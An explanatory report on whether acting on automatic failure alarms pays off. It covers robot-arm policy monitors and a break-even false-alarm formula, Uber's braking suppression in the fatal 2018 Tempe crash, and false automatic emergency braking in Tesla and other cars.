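The researchers tested two policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. In the main test, each policy attempted 481 variants of ten simulated tasks, with disturbances such as sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of them and π0.5 failed 55. The researchers also weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, which made it fail in 34% of runs at one noise level and 58% at another. Including some undisturbed comparison runs, there were 1,562 runs and 262 failures. In every failure, the robot reached the 220-time-step limit without finishing the task.

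The simulator saved its complete state every eight or ten steps, so the researchers could return to a moment in a run and try two responses from exactly the same position. The policy either continued or was interrupted by a scripted recovery of 20 or 30 steps, in which the arm froze, lowered and released anything it was gripping, and backed away before the policy resumed control. The researchers tried each response at least four times per saved moment, with small random changes to the arm's movements, for a total of 128,340 replays. As a check, they repeated 3,000 replays, and the joint positions matched the recorded ones exactly every time.

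A moment counted as recoverable if the robot had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of finishing in the time left. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures contained a recoverable moment if the policy continued, but 33 did with the scripted recovery. The last such moment typically came at step 44 with continuation and step 64 with recovery. For π0.5, the count was 25 of 55 either way. For the weakened policy, the script reduced the count from 50 to 43 of 51 failures at the lower noise level and from 51 to 41 of 87 at the higher. Whether an alarm at a given moment is useful can therefore depend on the fallback.

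### The break-even false-alarm rate

A third response is to stop, reset the scene and start again, repeating this until the robot completes a task. The researchers calculated the resets and running time this would take instead of replaying it. They counted a reset as one unit and scaled running time so that a typical successful run counted as a tenth of a unit.

In a run that is going to fail, the robot will need a reset and a new attempt whether or not the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm saves only the remaining running time. In a run that would have succeeded, a false alarm adds a reset and a whole new attempt, less the time the robot would have needed to finish. Let

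- p be the share of runs that fail
- d be the share of failures that set off an alarm
- c be the cost of one time step
- T_f be the length of a failed run, and t_d the average step at which its alarm comes
- f be the false-alarm rate, per otherwise successful run
- T_s be the length that the falsely stopped runs would have had, and t_fa the average step at which the false alarm comes
- C be the average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes.

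The average saving per attempt is p × d × c(T_f − t_d). The average loss is (1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]. Setting the two equal gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

This applies the general cost rule to a whole monitor. It multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of what a correct alarm saves to what a false alarm loses.

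The published example is a simple monitor that counts how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of runs failed, so the odds of failure were 0.159. The monitor flagged 87.9% of failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. A typical successful run took 97 steps, so each step cost 0.1/97, or 0.00103 resets, and stopping a failure 87 steps early saved 0.09 resets. False alarms came at step 62 on average, in runs that would have ended at step 116, and C was 0.297. Each false alarm therefore cost 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or 1.24 resets, and

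f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.24 = 1.0%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms led to 0.084 more resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139) than never intervening, an increase of 28%.

One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 correctly stopped failures, which limits how much a better detector could help. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. The exact rate depends on which successful runs the detector stops by mistake, and when.

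The cost of a reset also matters, though less than one might expect. *RESCUE* reports that the monitor still lost money when a reset cost as much as two typical successful runs instead of ten. With the same inputs, a reset that cost as much as one run would raise the break-even rate to 6.3%, still below 7.25%, and free resets would raise it to about 15%.

The formula also treats every new attempt as a random draw from all the tasks. That is questionable here, because in 52 of the 66 failures the researchers found no moment, however early, from which the policy could recover by continuing. The policy would probably fail many of these task variants repeatedly. If the robot had to keep retrying the same variant, an early stop would save time on each failed try, and the break-even rate would be somewhat higher.

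### What the monitors cost

The researchers tested several other monitors. One measured how abruptly the movement commands changed, and another measured how much eight sampled movements differed from one another. Two more, modeled on an earlier detector called SAFE, were small neural networks that used the policy's internal signals. They set each monitor's threshold to stop 5% of successful runs in one dataset, then measured the results on other runs. The table gives the extra cost per completed task, in resets, compared with never intervening. A dash marks a combination with no published figure. The π0.5 figure for the first monitor was calculated by putting its published inputs into the formula.

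| Stopping rule | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since progress | +0.084 | +0.085 |
| Abrupt commands | +0.056 | +0.070 |
| Disagreement between samples | – | +0.024 |
| SAFE-style network | +0.499 | – |
| Fixed clock, stopping at step 168 | +0.004 | – |

The clock used no sensors and stopped any run still going at step 168. Its cost was indistinguishable from that of never intervening. It did better than the time-since-progress monitor because few successful runs reach that step.

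The 5% target might have been the wrong choice, so the researchers also picked thresholds that minimized cost. In five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, the threshold was so high that the monitor raised no alarms on the test runs. Only one combination had a lower average cost than never intervening. The difference was 0.006 resets, and its confidence interval included zero.

### Why the usual measures approved them

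Researchers normally choose between monitors by measures of detection and timing. *RESCUE* applied five such measures to its monitors across several sets of runs. A monitor passed a measure if the measure's 95% confidence interval lay wholly on the favourable side of a reference value. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts on these measures, but in none of 15 separate verdicts on cost compared with never intervening.

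These counts don't come from independent tests, because the measures are related and the sets of runs overlap. The count of zero also doesn't mean that every monitor lost money in every set, since a small saving with a wide interval would not count as approval.

Part of the disagreement comes from the way the simulated runs ended. Three of the measures were versions of the AUROC, which is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. The time-since-progress monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 over the early part of each run. An alarm at step 215 is almost useless if the robot runs out of time at step 220.

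Measures that reward early detection did not solve the problem. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure that scores the timing of alarms in the same way as *ReAP* and weighs it against the share of alarms that are right. The *RESCUE* monitors passed on this measure in all 15 cases. The measure includes no penalty for resets, and it covers every useful threshold at once, whereas a working robot uses only one.

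Comparing a monitor with random alarms at the same rate was no better as a test. Five of the 15 cases passed, but a time-since-progress monitor that the researchers had deliberately inverted also passed in all four sets of runs where they tried it.

Better probabilities would not necessarily help either. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They found that correcting a confidence score almost perfectly did not improve the decisions based on it, because two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different responses.

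### Targets and actual rates

The SAFE-style network had the largest gap between its target and its actual false-alarm rate. It ranked failures well, but with a threshold chosen to stop 5% of successful runs, it stopped 26.5% on average. The researchers tested it on tasks it had not seen in training, which probably raised its scores. The simpler monitors came closer to the target, at about 7%, but their test runs were variants of familiar tasks, so their rates on new tasks could be worse.

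Even if closing this gap had brought the time-since-progress monitor's false-alarm rate to exactly 5%, the formula predicts that the monitor would still have added about 0.05 resets per completed task. The sampling-disagreement monitor's actual false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, low enough for an ideal detector to be worth using, but acting on its alarms also produced a net loss, presumably because it missed too many failures or caught them too late.

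Other 2026 experiments show that the gap depends heavily on the runs used to build the detector. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for simulated household robots that predicts what the camera should see next and raises an alarm when the actual view differs. At a 5% target, the monitor interrupted 4.8% of successful runs in normal conditions. With harmless changes, such as slight camera shake or a new background, the rate rose to 6.5%. A version trained without such changes interrupted 14.8%.

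In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) applied a similar remedy to SAFE itself. They added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. On a real arm running π0, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

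Designers can only include the changes they think of, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) names worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators as other possible changes. A factory using the break-even formula therefore needs the false-alarm rate from its own recent runs rather than the target on the detector's data sheet.

### A cheaper response and a less reliable robot

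Changing the response helped more than changing the monitor. When *RESCUE* answered the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. The script takes at most 30 steps, equivalent to about 0.03 resets, while each false alarm from the time-since-progress monitor was equivalent to 1.24 resets when it led to a reset. The improvement was smaller than these figures suggest, perhaps because the script sometimes spoiled a run that was going well. Even with the scripted recovery, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in the main tests.

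Some monitors helped when the policy failed more often. With the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the SAFE-style monitor did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest improvement was 0.043 resets per completed task, in the runs with a 34% failure rate. The tally of 0 out of 15 does not count these improvements, probably because it used wider confidence intervals that allowed for variants of the same task failing together.

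Acting on alarms may not help even when failures are frequent. In the runs with a 58% failure rate, an otherwise ideal detector could have a false-alarm rate of only about 10% before acting on its alarms did more harm than good, because the fresh attempt after a false alarm was itself likely to fail. The time-since-progress monitor had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% in these runs, but using it still added 0.26 resets per completed task because it missed some failures and caught others late.

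Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found the same dependence on failure rates in language-model agents. A second model predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, and each alarm either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. On questions that required several pieces of evidence, the interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% but barely changed another's. In a simulated household, the warnings raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

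Their rule compares two rates. Let r be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and b the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervening raises the success rate only if

p > b / (r + b)

In a 50-task trial in the simulated household, the intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded. It could therefore help only if more than 82% of runs failed without it, and about 89% did. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a small trial like this before turning on automatic intervention.

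The household robots in *CheckVLA* had a much gentler fallback. After an alarm, the policy rewrote the rest of its current sequence of movements while the robot kept working. This rescued 21.6% of failing runs and spoiled 2.7% of successful ones, so by the same rule it would help whenever more than 11% of runs failed. About 39% failed without the fallback, and the success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.9% with it. These figures count finished tasks and leave out the extra computing, which Liu and colleagues put at 18% more running time. A factory robot that fails once in a thousand runs would be far below the 11% threshold, so even this fallback would probably lower its success rate.

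### When a failure breaks something

No failure in *RESCUE* damaged anything. A robot that ran out of time needed the same reset as a robot that the monitor had stopped early, so an alarm could save only time. To include damage, let D be its average cost per failure, in resets, and suppose that every alarm comes early enough to prevent it. The break-even rate becomes

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × [c(T_f − t_d) + D] / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa) + pD / (1 − p)]

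The D in the upper bracket is the damage that a correct alarm prevents. The last term in the lower bracket is there because a fresh attempt after a false alarm might also end in damage. With the other figures for OpenVLA-OFT and the time-since-progress monitor unchanged, the results are:

| Average damage per failure, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% |
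| 0.5 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 82% |

At its actual rate of 7.25%, the monitor would become worth using once the average damage per failure reached the equivalent of 0.6 resets. This could happen if one failure in a hundred broke something worth 60 resets, or if nothing broke but the scene took 60% longer to reset after a complete failure than after an early stop.

The second possibility is quite realistic. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a real robot practised placing cubes under two rules, and a person helped when necessary. Under one rule, each success took an average of 57 seconds of robot time. After the robot knocked cubes out of reach, the person once spent 130 seconds on a repair that *RESCUE* would count as an ordinary reset.

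When failures are very expensive, the break-even rate approaches but never exceeds 88%, the share of failures this monitor detects. A monitor that stopped 88% of good runs and 88% of bad ones would be no better than a random alarm. The runs it left alone would fail as often as before, so the robot would do as much damage per completed task.

The figures in the table also hold only if the alarm comes before the damage, which is doubtful for this monitor. If only half of the correct alarms came in time, the break-even rate for damage equal to one reset would fall from 10.9% to 5.9%. In the *RESCUE* failures that had a recoverable moment and ended with a dropped object, the drop typically came 34 steps after the last recoverable moment, at roughly step 80. The monitor's average alarm came at step 133. A dropped glass would already be broken by then, and the break-even rate would be no higher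 than the original 1%.

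## Uber's suppressed braking and the 2018 Tempe crash

Acting on an alarm could save only time in the robot-arm experiments, but in a car it can save a life. Uber's engineers nevertheless programmed their self-driving test cars to hold back emergency braking because they worried the cars would brake hard for dangers that did not exist. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

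The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, gives the fullest account in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It drove itself only on mapped routes, and Uber's fleet had already driven the crash route about 50,000 times.

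### The last 5.6 seconds

The table uses data the car recorded. The last column, calculated from the recorded speeds, gives the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²).

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
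| 5.2 | Lidar classified her as an unknown, stationary object | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Lidar classified her as a vehicle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object | 2.7 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Lidar classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | 4.0 m/s² |
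| 1.5 | Lidar classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Lidar classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, the software recognised an emergency, and action suppression began | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Suppression ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown | Impossible |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel | Impossible |
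| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | – |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

For about three seconds after the first detection, moderate braking would have been enough. The car did not brake because the software never predicted that Herzberg would cross its path. The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, so it lost the record of her steady walk across the road. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

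Of the 5.6 seconds available, the software lost 4.4 before it recognised any emergency. Suppression used up one of the remaining 1.2.

### How action suppression worked

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. It then held back any planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take control during that second, but the software gave no sound or light to alert them.

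If the hazard was still there when the one-second delay ended, and the car could avoid a collision within the two braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

In an emergency, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 45 mph would travel another 20 metres during the pause. If the obstacle was real, avoiding it would then take even harder braking, so the car would usually slow only gradually. It was likely to brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or the software had found a better path.

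Removing the pause alone would not have helped Herzberg much. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

### Why Volvo's own braking was off

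The XC90's factory-installed City Safety system warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. It worked normally when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber told investigators this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not resolve conflicting commands from the two systems. Streetsblog USA reported a similar explanation from Uber, which said Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

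Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research staged the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

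Uber broke no federal rule by switching off City Safety, because US safety standards did not require automatic emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that Uber had increased the risk by removing this layer of protection without fully replacing it. Leaving City Safety on would have had a drawback, since factory braking systems also brake falsely sometimes, but its technical conflict with Uber's system proved solvable. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

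### How the preliminary report differed

Many accounts of the crash follow the preliminary report of May 2018, which made Uber's restriction sound simpler than it was. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking was "disabled". KQED reported that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the driver. According to the final report, the car could brake at up to 7 m/s² in an emergency, but only after the one-second pause and only if braking would prevent the collision. An alert did sound, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* wrongly describes the alert as sounding at the same time as the suppression.

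Some timings also changed after the preliminary report, which put the first detection at about six seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. According to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018), the preliminary report said the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It left out the repeated changes in classification that explain why the software failed to predict her path.

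The largest change concerned the operator. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's interface and that neither of her phones was in use. Later evidence contradicted her, showing that she had not touched the interface tablet for 19 minutes and that her phone had streamed the show throughout the trip.

### Smooth rides, mileage and the chief executive

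Uber told investigators that it introduced suppression because false alarms might cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. The board did not find that ride comfort or a demonstration influenced the decision. The evidence that they did comes from journalists, who relied on leaked documents and mostly unnamed employees.

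Uber was measuring comfort a year before the crash, according to the leaked documents. An internal report from March 2017 counted miles between "bad experiences" as well as miles between human interventions. On one Tempe loop, CityLab (2018) reported, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, warned in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that one week of figures reveals little about progress, and that drivers probably often intervened out of caution.

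By March 2018, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to Wakabayshi (2018) in *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, which is based on 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed people. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, although the roads and the reasons for intervening may have differed. Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free*, cites a rise in Uber's total test mileage from one million in September 2017 to over three million at the time of the crash.

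Meanwhile, the unit was preparing to give Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a ride in about April 2018. He had considered closing the unit, and its Arizona team hoped to take him on a trip without human intervention, according to unnamed people in the New York Times article that Boing Boing (2018) quotes.

The most direct evidence about braking comes from Business Insider, which interviewed seven unnamed current and former employees and viewed internal emails. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Their stated reason was that such manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later, they restored some of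 the swerving but not the hard braking.

One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, and others believed that the unit's leaders wanted the car to seem more advanced than it was. The timing fits that explanation, but the engineers did not mention comfort in their email. Comfort and safety are also hard to separate as motives, because a car that brakes hard at nothing is both uncomfortable and dangerous. The emails may describe an earlier version of the software, since the final report describes a narrower restriction on braking.

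Uber came closest to confirming the pressure over mileage in its own safety report, which, according to Business Insider, acknowledged that some of the company's measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, but Uber said that only a few people had received them and that they had since ended. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, emailed senior managers to warn of frequent accidents, according to a leaked copy of the email reported by Sherman (2018) in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*.

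### The case for suppression

A driver close behind may be unable to stop when the car in front brakes hard for no visible reason. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. This fits the engineers' concern, but the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed a false alarm, and drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason.

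False alarms seem to have been a problem. Employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects, and that the cars would then stop or call for remote assistance. Uber denied this and said its cars stopped only for actual branches in the road.

Under the general cost rule, frequent false alarms justify requiring stronger evidence before braking, but not waiting a full second regardless of the evidence or braking gently once a collision is unavoidable. A pedestrian hit at 20 mph is much more likely to survive than one hit at 39 mph. A better rule could have weighed that benefit against the risk of being hit from behind, for example by braking harder when the rear sensors showed an empty road.

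Suppressing the braking could be defended on the grounds that a hazard that appears suddenly at close range is more likely to be a sensor error than one the car has tracked for several seconds. But in Tempe the hazard seemed sudden only because the software kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions as it reclassified her. If these unstable classifications also caused false alarms, suppression was treating a symptom of a fault that also made the car slower to recognise real dangers.

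The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. Its narrower formal finding criticised the refusal to brake when a crash was unavoidable. It said the risk this added depended on the other layers of protection. The operator was the main layer left, because Volvo's braking was turned off.

### The human backup

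Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, this operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

The one-second pause could help only an operator who had already seen the danger. Even an alert at the start of suppression would have left the operator 1.2 seconds to respond. She had taken three seconds to assume control earlier in the trip, when the system warned her that it was disengaging. That warning may have been less urgent, but a design that depends on a much faster response needs an operator who is constantly ready.

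People are poor at staying ready to take over. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Operators who trust a silent monitor can therefore stop watching closely, which removes the backup its designers rely on.

Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet. The change allowed the company to put more cars on the road. According to Matousek, some employees warned that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert. Uber replied that the second person's job had been to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. The NTSB still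 considered the change the loss of a safety layer, because a second person could have spotted the danger or reminded the driver to watch the road.

Cameras inside the cars could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

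The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

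Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this ranking is inconsistent, because the board treated the loss of vigilance as inevitable but named the person who lost it as the probable cause. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* mainly blames the operator and the lack of a good protocol for operators, on the grounds that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes. Both criticisms support the conclusion that if a company suppresses a car's emergency response because a person will cover for it, the company has to verify that the person is watching.

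### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. Each car again carried two employees. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a separate safety department under an experienced manager. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi admitted to staff that the company bore some of the blame. When testing resumed, however, some employees told the same outlet that they doubted the culture had changed.

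The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber shortened the suppression period in stages, checking the effect as it went, and then removed it. The cars could also brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version of the software, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have avoided her.

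Uber reported no increase in false alarms or false hard braking after it removed suppression. This result is the company's own, and it comes from cars that drove no faster than 25 mph and had many other software changes. It does not show that the cars could have done without suppression at 45 mph in 2018, when their software classified objects less consistently and a sudden stop would have been more dangerous.

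## False automatic braking in ordinary cars

Volvo's City Safety, which Uber switched off in its test cars, is one version of automatic emergency braking (AEB). An AEB system monitors the road ahead with a camera, radar or both. It brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted, usually after sounding a forward-collision warning. The normal controller in these cars is a person, so a false alarm interrupts someone who was driving properly.

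Nearly every new car in the United States now has automatic emergency braking (AEB). Twenty manufacturers have fulfilled a 2016 pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. The pledge set a low standard. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. These criteria did not limit false braking.

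### How the car decides to brake

The basic measure is time to collision, which is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 60 mph, 40 metres behind a lorry doing 40 mph, is closing at about 9 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4.5 seconds. Manufacturers set their own thresholds, but typically the car warns the driver first, then brakes lightly, then brakes hard as the time runs down.

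The system also has to determine that the object is real, solid and in the car's path. It can track the object over several camera frames before acting, or require the camera and the radar to agree. Requiring agreement is the "both" rule from the robot-arm detectors, and it likewise makes the system miss more real obstacles.

Designers also have to allow for drivers who are closing fast on a stopped car but intend to change lanes, because hard braking at that moment would be a nuisance. Many systems therefore delay braking until it is nearly too late to steer around the car.

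How well this works depends on speed. To stop short of a stationary object, a car travelling at speed v with deceleration a must start braking when the time to collision is v/(2a). At 8 m/s², that is 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.7 seconds at 62 mph. Steering around the object requires moving about 1.8 metres sideways, which takes about 0.85 seconds at any speed if the sideways acceleration is 5 m/s².

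At 25 mph, the car can still stop in time if it waits to brake until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. At 62 mph, it must brake almost a second before that point. If it waits, it will hit the obstacle at about 44 mph. Better sensors can't remove this conflict between preventing crashes and avoiding unnecessary braking, because they can't detect what the driver intends to do.

### Bridges, shadows, steel plates and parked cars

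Radar measures distance and closing speed well, but many car radars measure height poorly. A steel bridge over the road, or a steel plate covering a trench, can return an echo much like that of a stopped vehicle. Designers can program the software to ignore echoes from stationary objects when the car is moving fast, but it may then ignore a stopped vehicle.

Cameras make different mistakes. The shadow under a bridge has a sharp, dark edge across the lane, which image-recognition software can mistake for the back of a vehicle. On a bend, parked cars can cause false alarms with either sensor, because a car at the kerb is straight ahead until the driver turns the wheel.

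vindecoder.site's *2021 Honda Accord Complaint* (2026) reproduces one owner's account of braking at shadows. The owner says the car brakes suddenly under two particular bridges, and that the driver behind once nearly hit it. Nobody has verified the account, but a car that brakes repeatedly in the same places is probably reacting to something fixed in the scene.

### Tesla's emergency braking, switched off for a day

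Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" features. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) traces the fault to two chips that lost contact with each other when the car came out of a low-power mode. The networks that interpret the video then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated negative velocities for other vehicles.

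An error like this can trigger braking at any reasonable threshold. A car 40 metres ahead travelling at the same speed poses no threat, but if the software wrongly calculates that the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the calculated time to collision falls to two seconds.

Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it disabled collision warning and automatic emergency braking "and/or" restored earlier software, so it is unclear how many cars lost emergency braking. Tesla reproduced the fault that evening, tested a correction overnight, and on Monday morning began installing it and switching both functions back on. Recall 21V-846 covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. By 12 November, every car had the correction or a later version.

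Switching AEB off for a day was probably the right decision. US police record roughly 1.7 million rear-end crashes a year among some 280 million vehicles, or about 6 per 1,000 vehicles. At that rate, one of the 11,728 cars would run into the vehicle in front about every five days. If AEB prevents half of those crashes, switching it off for a day would cause about a tenth of a crash on average. The faulty software had prompted up to 39 reports in about a day, so leaving it on would have been worse if more than about one false alarm in 400 caused a comparable crash. The result would be different if the repair had taken months, or if false braking had affected only a few cars.

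### Tesla's cruise control

A larger Tesla case involved driving features other than AEB, although it is often described as false emergency braking. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating sudden slowing in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the opening notice, listed 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 cars. The cars braked while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving features was in use. These features adjust speed continuously, and they slowed the cars without the warnings that accompany AEB.

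NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. The investigation had by then covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the regulator, with no crashes, according to the agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes without stopping. NHTSA concluded that the hazard was low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

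Some of the complaint and field data were consistent with an effect from Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which may have caused false braking by removing the second sensor that checked the cameras. However, publicity also affected the complaints, which rose around the time of the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. Tesla released software changes in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The changes probably helped, although owners may also have become used to the braking or stopped reporting it.

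Complaints to a regulator are a poor measure of how often false braking occurs. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports from all sources in this case, about 22 times the number of complaints it had received directly. Even that total would leave out drivers who pressed the accelerator and did not report the braking.

### Honda's emergency braking

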